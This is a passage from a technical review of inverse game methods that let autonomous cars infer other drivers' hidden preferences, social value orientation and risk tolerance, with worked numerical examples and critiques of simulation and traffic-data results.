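The observing car's belief about these parameters is a Gaussian distribution, with a mean for each parameter and a covariance matrix for the uncertainty. In the experiments, every parameter started with a mean of 1 and a variance of 25. An unscented Kalman filter updates the belief after each observation. Like the particle filter, it tests several guesses at the parameter values, but it places them systematically and needs far fewer.

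1. The filter widens the belief slightly, because preferences may drift over time.
2. It picks a set of guesses known as sigma points: the mean, plus two points on opposite sides of it for each hidden parameter. With two other drivers there are six parameters and 13 sigma points.
3. For each sigma point, it solves the game that the cars faced one time step earlier, using that guess for the other drivers' preferences. It then moves all the cars forward by one step.
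4. It compares the predicted states with the state the sensors have just measured.
5. It shifts the mean towards the guesses that predicted well and narrows the covariance.

The size of the shift depends on the Kalman gain K, which is the covariance between the parameter and the predicted measurement, divided by the variance of that measurement. Suppose the belief about one driver's desired speed has a mean of 25 m/s and a standard deviation of 5 m/s. For simple arithmetic, the outer sigma points are at 20 and 30 m/s, with a weight of one half each. The games solved for 20, 25 and 30 m/s predict that the car will be travelling at 24.8, 25.0 and 25.2 m/s, so the covariance is 1.0. The predictions have a variance of 0.04, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s adds 0.01, so K is 1.0 / 0.05 = 20. If the sensors measure 25.1 m/s, the new estimate is 25 + 20 × 0.1 = 27 m/s, and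 the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 m/s.

After each update, the observing car solves one more game with the new mean, carries out the first step of its own part of the solution, and starts again.

### Turning doubt about a driver into a safety zone

Relying on a single best estimate would be dangerous in the first second or so, when the estimate is still very uncertain. Le Cleac'h and colleagues instead reuse the trajectories that the filter has already computed for each sigma point, which takes almost no extra computation. At each future moment, they fit an ellipse around the sampled positions of the other car, large enough to cover, for example, 95% of the distribution, and forbid the observing car from entering it. The ellipses are large when the sigma points lead to very different trajectories, and they shrink as the estimate improves.

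In their demonstration, an obstacle blocks the lane of a human-driven car, whose driver may cut in front of the observing car or wait for it to pass. At first the ellipses cover both possibilities and the observing car slows down. Once the other driver's motion suggests that they will wait, the zone shrinks and the observing car speeds up and passes. Without the safety zone, the observing car does not slow down.

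### Results in simulation

The team tested the method on overtaking, ramp merging and avoiding an obstacle, with random starting positions and preferences. In the median of 50 simulations, the error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100 within 12 seconds and the error in desired lane by a factor of 20, but the error in aggressiveness only halved.

Predictions improved much faster. The error in a three-second forecast of the other cars' trajectories started at around 4 m, and after about one second it was close to that of an oracle, a version of the planner given everyone's true preferences. Forecasts that assumed constant speed in a straight line were nearly as good as the inverse game's when overtaking, but clearly worse at the ramp. Around the obstacle, the inverse game had about half the error of the straight-line forecast once the estimates had settled. Since forecasts became accurate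 while the aggressiveness estimate was still poor, an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

With two players, counting the observing car, the planner updated 132 times a second on a 16-core processor. The rate fell steeply, to 38 with three players and 11 with four, because each extra driver both adds sigma points and makes every game harder to solve. The time per update also varied widely. With three players, it averaged 26 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 38 milliseconds.

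The simulated drivers made the task easier than real drivers would. They solved the same kind of game as the observing car, with the same unicycle model and form of cost function. The paper describes them in one place as knowing everyone's true preferences and in another as having noisy estimates of them. Real drivers can misjudge one another's preferences, but the method assumes the other drivers know them, so the observing car does not have to estimate what the others believe about each other.

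### Why distance hides aggressiveness

If all the cars stay more than D apart, the closeness penalty is zero whatever the value of γ. Sigma points that differ only in γ then predict the same motion, so the covariance between γ and the measurement is zero, and so is the Kalman gain for γ. The measurements therefore provide no information about aggressiveness, however many the filter receives.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is not a serious problem in practice, because γ does not affect the forecast while the cars are far apart and becomes observable once they are close enough for it to matter. Their argument is strengthened by the fact that drivers in the model plan ahead. A driver who expects another car to come close within the next three seconds adjusts early, which provides evidence about γ before the cars are close.

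However, a planner has to forecast what would happen if it approached, as well as what will happen if it does not. For example, an observing car may be travelling at 25 m/s on a ramp that comes close to the main road only at its end, where another car will arrive at about the same time. To stop before the end at a comfortable 3 m/s², it must start braking 104 m away, or 4.2 seconds before it would arrive at its present speed. If the other driver looks three seconds ahead, they have not yet begun to respond to the merge, so their motion reveals nothing about γ. The observing car has to commit, or give up its comfortable stop, without that evidence. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it can wait until 2.1 seconds before the end, leaving about 0.9 seconds to watch the other driver react. It may also be able to slow down a little and merge behind. The reply therefore holds only when the observing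 car can still back out acceptably after the other driver starts to respond.

The safety zone helps here because a wide belief about γ produces a wide spread of forecasts for the approach, which makes the observing car slow down. This accounts for the uncertainty but does not resolve it. The planner also won't edge over slightly just to find out whether the other driver makes room, because it plans with the current mean and does not account for the value of information.

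Recordings of ordinary traffic confirm that a driver's preferences can be hard to infer from trajectories and that not knowing them hardly affects predictions. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a game to the trajectories of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. Each driver had a weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, which plays the same role as γ. The penalty is strong only if the predicted separation between two vehicles is less than about 3 m, but the median predicted separation in the recordings was 9 to 13 m. The trajectories were not enough to identify the weight for 71% of the drivers tested, and varying it a hundredfold typically changed the prediction error by only 0.06 m.

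Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 tighter encounters by shifting recorded vehicles in time so that pairs would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 for both vehicles reduced the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. The weight therefore had a large effect on the outcome when vehicles came close, even though the recordings barely constrain it.

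They suggest choosing such weights to meet safety targets instead of estimating them. With a stiffer penalty on contact, this removed every collision in the 93 encounters. That is reasonable for designing a traffic simulator, but it would be a poor rule for an observing car, because giving every other driver a high weight means expecting all of them to make room.

### Working from noisy and incomplete measurements

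LUCIDGames needs a measurement of every car's full state, including its speed. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, removed this requirement. Their method treats the true trajectory, the controls and the preferences as unknown, and searches for the combination that makes the sensor readings most probable:

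maximise p(readings | trajectory, controls) over θ, the trajectory and the controls

subject to the trajectory and controls being a Nash equilibrium for θ

They impose the second line by requiring the derivative of each driver's cost to be zero, as in the example with two converging cars, while the trajectory obeys the shared unicycle equations. Both constraints help the observer infer speed when it isn't measured. The equations of motion link speed to successive positions, and the equilibrium condition rules out motions that no set of preferences would explain.

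The team compared the joint method with a two-stage method that first reconstructs the trajectory from the equations of motion alone and then fits the preferences to it. They tested both on 880 simulated 25-second recordings of two cars avoiding each other, at 22 levels of noise. In 104 cases the two-stage method returned preferences for which the game had no usable solution, and this rose to 218 when the observer could not measure speed. The joint method never failed in this way, and its estimates became less accurate only gradually as noise increased. It also did better in a freeway scenario with five cars. However, the simulated drivers were at an equilibrium. If real drivers are not, the joint method could infer missing speeds wrongly, because it relies on the equilibrium condition to fill them in.

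Peters and colleagues also use a different closeness penalty, the negative logarithm of the squared distance. Its slope never reaches zero. The slope's magnitude is 2 divided by the distance, so at 100 m the penalty still has a tenth of the effect it has at 10 m. Under this cost function, aggressiveness is hard but not impossible to measure at a distance. An observer who adopts it gains information from distant interactions only if drivers do respond faintly to distant cars. Otherwise, the observer will mistake small movements with other causes for evidence about aggressiveness.

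### Adding limits on what the cars can do

The joint method could not handle inequality constraints, such as a maximum acceleration or a minimum distance between cars. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, added them by making the game solver differentiable. For a given θ, their solver returns the equilibrium trajectories and how they would change if θ changed slightly. The observing car simulates the game with its current estimate of θ, measures the mismatch with the observed positions, and adjusts θ to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this up to 30 times and then plans its own motion with the result.

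To find the derivative, the solver sorts the quantities in the solution into those at a limit and those free to move. A quantity at a limit stays there when θ changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. For the rest, the solver uses the fact that the equilibrium conditions F(z, θ) = 0 must continue to hold, which gives

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where z contains the free quantities.

The zero derivative helps an observer separate the driver's preferences from the vehicle's limits. In the earlier example, the truck could provide no more than 0.8 m of space. If the observer includes that limit in the model, any γ of 0.5 or more explains the motion equally well, and the derivative is zero throughout that range. The observer can conclude that the driver is no more aggressive than a γ of 0.5 implies, but cannot narrow γ further. This requires knowing the truck's limit. Liu and colleagues estimated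 only preferences, though they note that the same derivatives could in principle be used to estimate constraints too.

The solver was tested on a simulated ramp merge in which the observing car had to infer the other drivers' desired speeds and lanes, but not their aggressiveness. All the cars followed the same kinematic bicycle model. The table gives the number of collisions in 100 runs.

| Planner | 3 cars | 5 cars | 7 cars |
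|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse game with constraints | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse game that ignores constraints when estimating | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Game that takes each car's initial speed and lane as its driver's preference | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Constant-speed forecasts, no game | 28 | 44 | 43 |

Most of the improvement over constant-speed forecasts came from modelling the interaction as a game, even with crude guesses about preferences. Inference and constraints made more difference in denser traffic. Computing each 0.1-second step took 0.08 seconds with three cars and 0.68 seconds with seven. Starting the search from a neural network's guess cut the time for seven cars by more than 60%, but the computation was still too slow for real-time use. The team also ran a simpler tracking game on a small wheeled robot, which followed another robot and then a person, taking about 0.035 seconds to compute each step.

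### Keeping more than one explanation alive

The gradient method returns one best-fitting θ, even when many values fit equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu et al., 2026) examines what happens when a planner acts on such an estimate. In its simulations, an observing car meets an oncoming car at an intersection without knowing whether the other driver will go straight or turn left across its path. Until the other car enters the intersection, both goals fit its motion almost equally well. The best-fit method may then return "straight" more or less arbitrarily, and the observing car commits to crossing.

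The alternative is to estimate a distribution over goals. LUCIDGames does this with a Gaussian, but its single peak cannot represent a driver who may do one of two quite different things. Jain and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the observations into a distribution over a few abstract numbers, and the decoder turns samples of those numbers into game parameters. During training, a differentiable solver computes the trajectories that those parameters would produce, and the networks are adjusted until the computed trajectories match the recorded ones. Training doesn't require labels for the drivers' true goals. Inference on the road doesn't need the solver, so drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds.

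In the runs where the oncoming car turned left and arrived first, a collision was counted whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true goal. The planner that used the whole distribution over goals had no collisions. A planner that acted only on the most probable goal in that distribution collided in 0.78% of runs, and the best-fit method collided in 17.05%. A planner that learned nothing from the other car's motion, and drew a goal from the distribution typical of all drivers, did about as badly at 17.83%. These runs test the same kind of early commitment as the ramp example, although the hidden quantity was a destination rather than aggressiveness. A planner can cope with late evidence if it keeps considering both explanations, but one that discards either of them may do no better than a planner that infers nothing.

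Desired speed can be unobservable too. In a simpler freeway test, one car followed another in a single lane. The method estimated the follower's desired speed precisely when the follower wanted to go slower than the leader. If the follower wanted to go faster but could not pass, the method returned a broad distribution with two peaks, close to the one it had learned for drivers in general.

Jain and colleagues also gave the networks a camera image of the other car. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. With the image, the planner could infer the goal before it had seen the car move. The collision rate in the most dangerous runs was 0.0% with the image, compared with 1.57% when the networks used trajectories alone.

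Images could also help distinguish the vehicle's effects on behaviour from the driver's, since a camera can recognise a truck. Jain and colleagues point out that trucks may be less likely to turn suddenly and sports cars more likely to be driven aggressively. In their games, however, every vehicle had the same kinematic bicycle model and the only unknown was the driver's goal. Recognising a truck could therefore change the observing car's estimate of the driver's goal, but not its estimate of how hard the truck could brake.

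### Do drivers play this kind of game?

All these methods assume that drivers are at a Nash equilibrium, and nearly all the tests used simulated drivers who were. The versions described so far also assume that each player chooses a complete sequence of controls, treating everyone else's sequence as fixed, and then solves the game again a moment later. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its players choose rules for responding to what the others do, and an extra cost term pulls them towards typical behaviour, more strongly when the situation is risky.

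The best evidence that real drivers anticipate one another comes from the Washington recordings. Khakpour and colleagues compared three versions of their model that differed only in how the drivers' plans were connected. In the Nash version, each driver minimised their own cost and anticipated the others' responses. In the independent version, each driver planned around fixed forecasts of the others. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimised the total cost. The team did not test intermediate levels of regard for others, which researchers describe using social value orientation.

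All three versions fitted the calibration trajectories about equally well, with average errors between 1.00 and 1.05 m. When predicting vehicles it had not been fitted to, from only their starting states and routes, the Nash version had an average error of 7.45 m, compared with 7.78 m for the independent version and 7.77 m for the cooperative one. For vehicles with another vehicle nearby, its error was 0.47 m lower than the independent version's and 0.42 m lower than the cooperative version's. Its advantage was much smaller for the rest, as one would expect if anticipation were the cause. The effect is statistically clear but small compared with the total error. When the models were also given each vehicle's final position, the differences were no longer significant. Khakpour and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a computational device and do not claim that drivers solve games.

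Other work gives reasons to doubt the equilibrium assumption. Kalantari, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts, although two drivers may interact differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that drivers do not reason about each other to unlimited depth and raises the problem of choosing between equilibria. At a narrow gap, "you go first" and "I go first" may both be equilibria, and an observer who assumes the wrong one will misread a driver who waits.

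One alternative is a quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes, and make worse mistakes less often. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers’ Bounded Rationality* (2025) fits such a model to recorded left turns. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) infers preferences by assuming one of two other rules. Drivers can coordinate through shared signals or expectations under the first rule, and they respond imperfectly to each other's last action under the second. The paper's tests used artificial games and simulated traffic, so the results do not establish which rule fits real drivers.

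The order in which drivers act also matters. In a Nash game like the one in LUCIDGames, everyone chooses at once, whereas in a leader-follower game one driver acts first and the other responds. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) looked for both patterns in six collections of recorded traffic, including the German highway recordings used to test the Intelligent Driver Model. Simultaneous and sequential changes of behaviour each made up a substantial share of the interactions. When drivers acted in sequence, the lead more often stayed with one driver than alternated. This suggests that no single type of game fits all traffic, although the timing of movements does not prove what drivers were thinking.

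An observer who assumes the wrong type of game can misjudge aggressiveness. If the drivers of the two converging cars both have a γ of 1 and choose at the same time, each provides 1.33 m of the 4 m they need. If driver 1 instead acts first, knowing that driver 2 will then provide half of whatever is still missing, driver 1 does best by providing only 0.8 m, and driver 2 provides 1.6 m. These are the same figures as in the original example, so an observer who assumes simultaneous choices will infer a γ of 0.5 for driver 1 and conclude that driver 1 is more aggressive, even though both drivers have the same preferences.

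## Regard for others and risk tolerance as hidden traits

Inverse games such as LUCIDGames measure aggressiveness by how little a driver minds being close to other cars. But drivers may accept a small gap for different reasons. One may not care that the car behind has to brake, while another may care but think a small chance of a collision is worth taking. Researchers quantify regard for others as an angle, a measure taken from social psychology, and risk tolerance as a number that sets how heavily rare bad outcomes count.

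### Social value orientation

A person's social value orientation (SVO) describes how they would divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. When two drivers interact, driver 1 maximises

g_1 = cos(φ_1) r_1 + sin(φ_1) r_2

where r_1 is driver 1's own reward, r_2 is the other driver's reward and φ_1 is driver 1's SVO angle. The rewards can cover delay, comfort, progress and the distance between the cars.

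| Orientation | Angle φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Angles in between are also possible. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychologists' measurements that put about half of people in the prosocial group and about 40% in the egoistic one, and argue that a model with SVO should therefore predict people better than a purely selfish one. On the Washington intersection recordings, the self-interested game of Khakpour and colleagues predicted vehicles slightly better than their cooperative version, which is roughly equivalent to setting every angle to 45°. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schwarting and colleagues, because neither version let the angle differ between drivers, and those differences are the reason for estimating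 it.

### Estimating the angle from motion

The observing car cannot ask other drivers for their angles, so it works backwards from their trajectories:

1. It takes a range of candidate angles for the other driver.
2. For each candidate, it solves the game for a Nash equilibrium, which gives a predicted trajectory.
3. It compares each prediction with what the other car did, and gives a higher likelihood to angles whose predictions were closer.
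4. It uses the resulting estimate to predict the other driver's next moves and plan its own.

The likelihood in step 3 falls off with distance like a bell curve. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 2 m, the prediction for a prosocial driver misses by 1 m and the prediction for an egoistic driver misses by 3 m. The likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1/8) and exp(−9/8), a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. An observer who initially considered the two types equally likely would now assign a 73% probability to the driver being prosocial. Schwarting and colleagues derive a second likelihood from how close the observed trajectory is to optimal for each candidate angle.

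Step 2 needs models of the vehicle and the rewards. The vehicle model is a transition function F_i, which gives car i's next state from its current state, acceleration and steering angle. Each car can have its own F_i in this notation, but the observer has to supply it. Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from the NGSIM highway recordings by inverse reinforcement learning.

### What the 25% reduction compares

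Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic, also from NGSIM. In the non-interactive baseline, each driver planned alone and treated the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table gives each method's mean squared position error relative to that baseline.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
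| Game with every driver egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle re-estimated over time | 0.753 |

The reported 25% cut in prediction error is the difference between the first and last rows. About 5 percentage points of it come from using a game at all. Estimating the angle cuts the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game. These errors are squared, so the 25% cut corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in metres.

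Re-estimating the angle during the merge worked better than keeping it fixed, but the angle may not measure a stable trait. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, both drivers look egoistic after two seconds, and the second car leaves too little room. At five seconds the second car drops back, and its estimated angle becomes more prosocial. Once the first car is in, the second closes up again and its estimate returns to egoistic. The driver's character is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds. The angle seems to summarise what the driver is doing at the moment, which can still improve a prediction.

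Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than other drivers (P < 0.002). This may reflect the situation more than the drivers themselves. A merging driver is running out of road, and if the learned rewards understate how much that matters, the inferred angle will be more competitive to compensate.

In simulation, where the true angle is known, the method recovered it only while the cars were interacting. In a simulated merge, the other driver had an angle of 80°, close to fully altruistic. The estimate was inaccurate and uncertain at first, converged quickly to the true value as the observing car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away after the merge. LUCIDGames similarly has difficulty estimating aggressiveness when cars are far apart.

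In a second simulation, the observing car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two egoistic drivers kept going, but a third, altruistic driver slowed down, and the observing car turned in the gap. Recognising that a driver is yielding helps the car avoid the frozen robot problem in heavy traffic. The simulation shows how the estimate would be useful, but its drivers followed the same kind of model as the planner.

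### The desired lane and speed must be known

Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that this method still requires knowing each driver's desired lane or speed, which LUCIDGames was designed to estimate. The objection is serious because recognising yielding requires comparing what the driver did with what they would have done otherwise.

Suppose a merging driver would benefit most if the car behind slowed to 21 m/s. The driver behind has a desired speed v_d and chooses a speed v to maximise

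−cos(φ) (v − v_d)² − sin(φ) (v − 21)²

The best speed is an average of v_d and 21 m/s, weighted by cos φ and sin φ. A prosocial driver (φ = 45°) who wants 27 m/s therefore drives at 24 m/s, as does an egoistic driver (φ = 0°) who wants 24 m/s. An observer who assumes that everyone wants 27 m/s will wrongly infer that the egoistic driver has φ = 45°.

The vehicle can cause the same mistake. If an egoistic driver wants to go 27 m/s but is in a loaded truck that cannot exceed 24 m/s on that hill, the truck moves exactly like the prosocial driver's car. To avoid the mistake, the observer would need to know the truck's limit as well as the driver's desired speed.

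*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates simulated traffic, points out that the formula has each driver weigh the other's whole reward, including a goal the driver generally cannot observe. The paper argues that regard for another driver can realistically cover only what can be inferred, such as that driver's safety and comfort. It also criticises using a single angle because this mixes up selfish drivers with reckless ones, who care little about themselves or anyone else. An angle records only the ratio of the two weights, so a driver with weights of 1 and 0 and a driver with weights of 0.1 and 0 both have an angle of 0°. *SocialDriveGen* therefore represents social motivation on two axes.

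### Orientation estimates from recent traffic data

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates the angle from three seconds of motion and feeds it to a neural network that predicts the next five. The method keeps a probability distribution over the angle and updates it as the car moves. The network also receives the observing car's planned trajectory. On the NGSIM recordings, the average error of its best sampled trajectory was 0.28 m, compared with 0.35 m for the best competing method. On the German HighD recordings, the errors were 0.24 m and 0.31 m.

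One merge in Zhou and colleagues' analysis gives reason to doubt the angles themselves. A car travelling at about 16 m/s wants to enter a lane where another car is moving at about 7 m/s. Both cars' estimated angles start near 0°. The slower car keeps its speed, and within a few seconds its estimated angle rises to about 135°, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as strong altruism. After the merge, the slower car speeds up and its estimated angle falls to about 22°.

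At 135° the cosine is negative, so the formula describes a driver who wants to lower their own reward. The swing also fits poorly with the paper's assumption that orientation stays the same during a short interaction. A simpler explanation is that the slow car was stuck in congestion and left a gap without meaning to. A heavy truck that accelerates slowly could leave the same gap. HighD records each vehicle's type and size, but the method uses only position, speed and acceleration.

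Other recent methods use a common standard, so they don't need to know a desired speed. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates an SVO angle in real time from two agents' motion, and each agent's own reward includes how far its speed differs from the human average. In ordinary traffic, a standard like this would probably make the driver of any slow vehicle look generous.

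*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) instead learns separate preference weights for each human driver. It predicts what the driver will do, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference from what the driver did. It adjusts only these weights, so a mismatch caused by the vehicle would change them too.

### Risk tolerance and entropic risk

The SVO angle describes how a driver weighs other people's outcomes, but a driver must also weigh outcomes that may not happen. A risk-neutral driver minimises the average cost. To model drivers who care more or less about rare disasters, many planners use the entropic risk measure:

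R_k(cost) = (1/k) log E[exp(k × cost)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes. When k is positive, the exponential gives large costs more weight than they would have in an ordinary average, and the logarithm and division by k convert the result back to units of cost. For k close to zero, the measure is approximately the average cost plus k/2 times the variance. A driver with a positive k is therefore risk-averse, and one with a negative k is risk-seeking.

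Consider a driver deciding whether to pull out into a gap. Waiting costs 2 for certain. Going costs nothing with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05, so its average cost is 1. With k = 0.01, the value of going is

100 × log(0.95 + 0.05 e^0.2) ≈ 1.1

which is less than 2, so the driver goes. With k = 0.2 it is

5 × log(0.95 + 0.05 e^4) ≈ 6.5

and the driver waits.

*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) points out that the measure is consistent over time, and that in the games studied there, players can choose their best action from the current state alone. With some other risk measures, players must also remember a great deal about the past. The main alternative in driving is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. In the example, the worst 10% of outcomes when going have an average cost of 10.

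### Tolerating a risk or not seeing one

A driver with k = 0.2 will also go if they think the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.005. The value of going is then 5 × log(0.995 + 0.005 e^4), or about 1.2. To an observer, this cautious driver with a low estimate of the danger looks just like the bold driver with k = 0.01.

The two explanations trade off along a curve. Going is worthwhile when the driver's estimate of the probability, p, satisfies

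p < (e^(2k) − 1) / (e^(20k) − 1)

A driver with k = 0.01 will go if they believe the chance of the bad outcome is below about 9%, while a driver with k = 0.2 will go only if they believe it is below about 0.9%. If the observer knows that the driver believes the chance is 5%, seeing them go shows that k is below about 0.07. If the driver might believe the chance is 0.5%, k could be anything up to about 0.24. The observer can therefore infer risk tolerance from a driver's choices only by knowing what chance the driver assumed, and most methods assume that all drivers assume the same one.

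Watching the driver in other situations can help in principle. Suppose one driver puts the chance of a bad outcome at 5% and has k = 0.2, while another puts it at 0.5% and has k = 0.387. Both treat going as a cost of about 6.5, so both wait whether waiting costs 2 or 6. If the bad outcome costs only 10, going is equivalent to a cost of about 1.4 for the first driver and 0.5 for the second. With a waiting cost of 1, the first driver waits and the second goes. But this comparison works only if each driver's estimate of the odds is the same in both situations, and on a real road, a gap with less at stake usually has different odds too.

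The true odds of a collision also depend on the car. Crossing 16 m of road from rest takes 4 seconds at 2 m/s² and 2.8 seconds at 4 m/s². A 5-second gap therefore leaves the slower car 1 second to spare and the quicker one 2.2 seconds. The driver of the quicker car may be right to put the chance of a collision at 0.5% rather than 5%. An observer who uses the same odds for both cars will mistake better acceleration for risk tolerance. Drivers can also misjudge their own cars, which adds further error.

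The weight drivers give to probabilities can be mistaken for risk tolerance, as can their beliefs about the odds. Some driver models use prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give rare events more weight than their probability warrants. A driver who knows that an event has a 0.5% chance but treats it as 5% makes the same choices as one who believes the chance is 5%. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the parameters of such models are difficult to calibrate from driving data.

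A driver who notices a car late may also look willing to accept a small gap. Khakpour and colleagues allowed for this by modelling each driver as responding to where the other vehicles had been up to three seconds earlier. For half the drivers they tested, they could not identify the delay from the trajectories.

Economists have faced this problem for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of their field as using people's choices to infer their rewards, their beliefs about what will happen next, and how heavily they discount the future. A common solution is to assume that people's beliefs match the true odds. This assumption is convenient when modelling drivers, but it rules out the possibility that a driver went because they misjudged the gap.

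### From driving style to risk tolerance

*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates k from CMetric, a general measure of driving style. An earlier planner could solve games between drivers with different values of k, but someone had to choose those values by hand.

CMetric treats traffic as a network in which each car is a point and the links record the distances between cars. It tracks how central each car is and how this changes. A car that speeds, overtakes or weaves through traffic gets a high score.

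To convert scores into risk tolerance, Chandra and colleagues first generated trajectories for simulated drivers with values of k between −5 (risk-seeking) and +5 (risk-averse). They calculated the CMetric score of each trajectory and fitted a straight line:

k = β_1 × CMetric + β_0

Higher scores correspond to lower values of k. A person drove a simulated car with a keyboard for five seconds, in four-lane traffic with eleven vehicles. The line converted the score from this drive into a value of k, which the planner then used to solve a merging game.

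The planner's trajectories changed as expected. Drivers with a negative k changed lanes more often, two risk-averse drivers kept further apart than two risk-seeking ones, and risk-averse drivers tended to yield. When 27 people watched two clips, generated with k = −2.4 and k = 3.7, 26 of them identified the aggressive driver. This is good evidence that k controls how aggressive the planner's driving looks, but it does not test whether the line gives the right k for a human, because nobody measured the human drivers' risk tolerance independently.

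Chandra and colleagues also calculated what happens if the planner wrongly assumes that a human is risk-neutral. The smallest distance between the two cars then differed from the expected distance by up to 0.0425 m, or 10%. They conclude that modelling the human makes navigation safer, but a difference of about 4 cm is weak support for that.

The method assumes that all drivers assign the same probabilities to what might happen. The game models uncertainty as random noise in the equations of motion, with the same distribution for every driver, so differences in style can only appear as differences in k. The method will therefore rate someone as risk-seeking if they overtake often because they are late or because they expect other drivers to brake.

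The vehicle affects the line too. Chandra and colleagues gave their two simulators identical settings, including the vehicles' dynamics. An earlier version of their paper explains that any difference in these settings could affect the relationship between CMetric and k. In real traffic, where cars accelerate and brake differently, using one line for every car could therefore assign different values of k to two equally cautious drivers.

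Chandra and colleagues considered using SVO instead of CMetric, but objected that it needs a lot of data to learn the reward functions in advance. The rewards do need this data, but Schwarting and colleagues estimate the SVO angle itself during driving. CMetric needs no learned rewards, but its score is less directly related to the driver's reasons for acting.

### Recent estimates of risk preference

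*Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) treats risk preference as a level that the driver tries to maintain. It assumes that drivers become bolder when the risk they perceive is below the level they find acceptable, and more careful when it is above. This assumption is used to calibrate a risk model from recorded trajectories, but trajectories do not record perceived risk. A driver who keeps a short gap may accept a high level of risk, or may perceive less danger than the model calculates.

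*Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) models each driver as belonging partly to a low-risk class and partly to a high-risk class, in proportions that change from moment to moment. The high-risk class describes drivers who are responding strongly to a possible conflict, often by braking or swerving, so a careful driver in a dangerous situation would belong mostly to it. Membership in this class is therefore useful for finding dangerous moments, but it is a poor measure of a driver's appetite for risk.

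*Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) models risk sensitivity in emergencies, such as when another car cuts in. In the model, drivers brake and steer harder as the danger grows. Emergencies should reveal how drivers respond to danger, but they are also when the vehicle's limits matter most. A driver who brakes fully in a van that can decelerate at only 5 m/s² will look calmer than one who does the same in a car that can decelerate at 8 m/s².

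A planner may not need a precise estimate of the trait if it allows for its own uncertainty. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a belief about whether a human driver is cooperative, neutral or aggressive. It can make small moves to draw out a response, which LUCIDGames does not do, and it adapts its safety margins to how certain it is. It uses CVaR to set the observing car's own caution, not to estimate the human's. In tests with human driving styles ranging from cooperative to aggressive, the controller kept the largest safety margin at intersections, but another risk-aware planner kept a larger one when merging.

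## When drivers do not know each other's preferences

An observing car that uses LUCIDGames starts with almost no information about the other drivers' preferences, but the method assumes those drivers fully know each other's preferences from the start. Most inverse games share this asymmetry. The assumption is convenient because a driver can work out a best response only by knowing the others' objectives. But two strangers who meet at a merge know no more about each other's preferences than the observing car does.

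The same assumption is easier to defend for the dynamics. Drivers have spent years watching cars move, so each can expect the others to know that a car cannot slide sideways into a gap or stop instantly from 30 m/s. They can also see whether the other vehicle is a truck. They have no comparable evidence of how much a stranger minds a small gap, which may depend on whether the stranger is late for work. Treating the dynamics f as common knowledge and the preferences θ as private is therefore a reasonable first approximation, although other drivers cannot see some things that affect the dynamics, such as worn brakes.

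### How a mistaken belief can look like aggressiveness

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of inference. Level-1 inference estimates one set of preferences per driver and assumes that the drivers all know each other's preferences. Level-2 inference estimates each driver's own preferences and what each driver thinks the others prefer.

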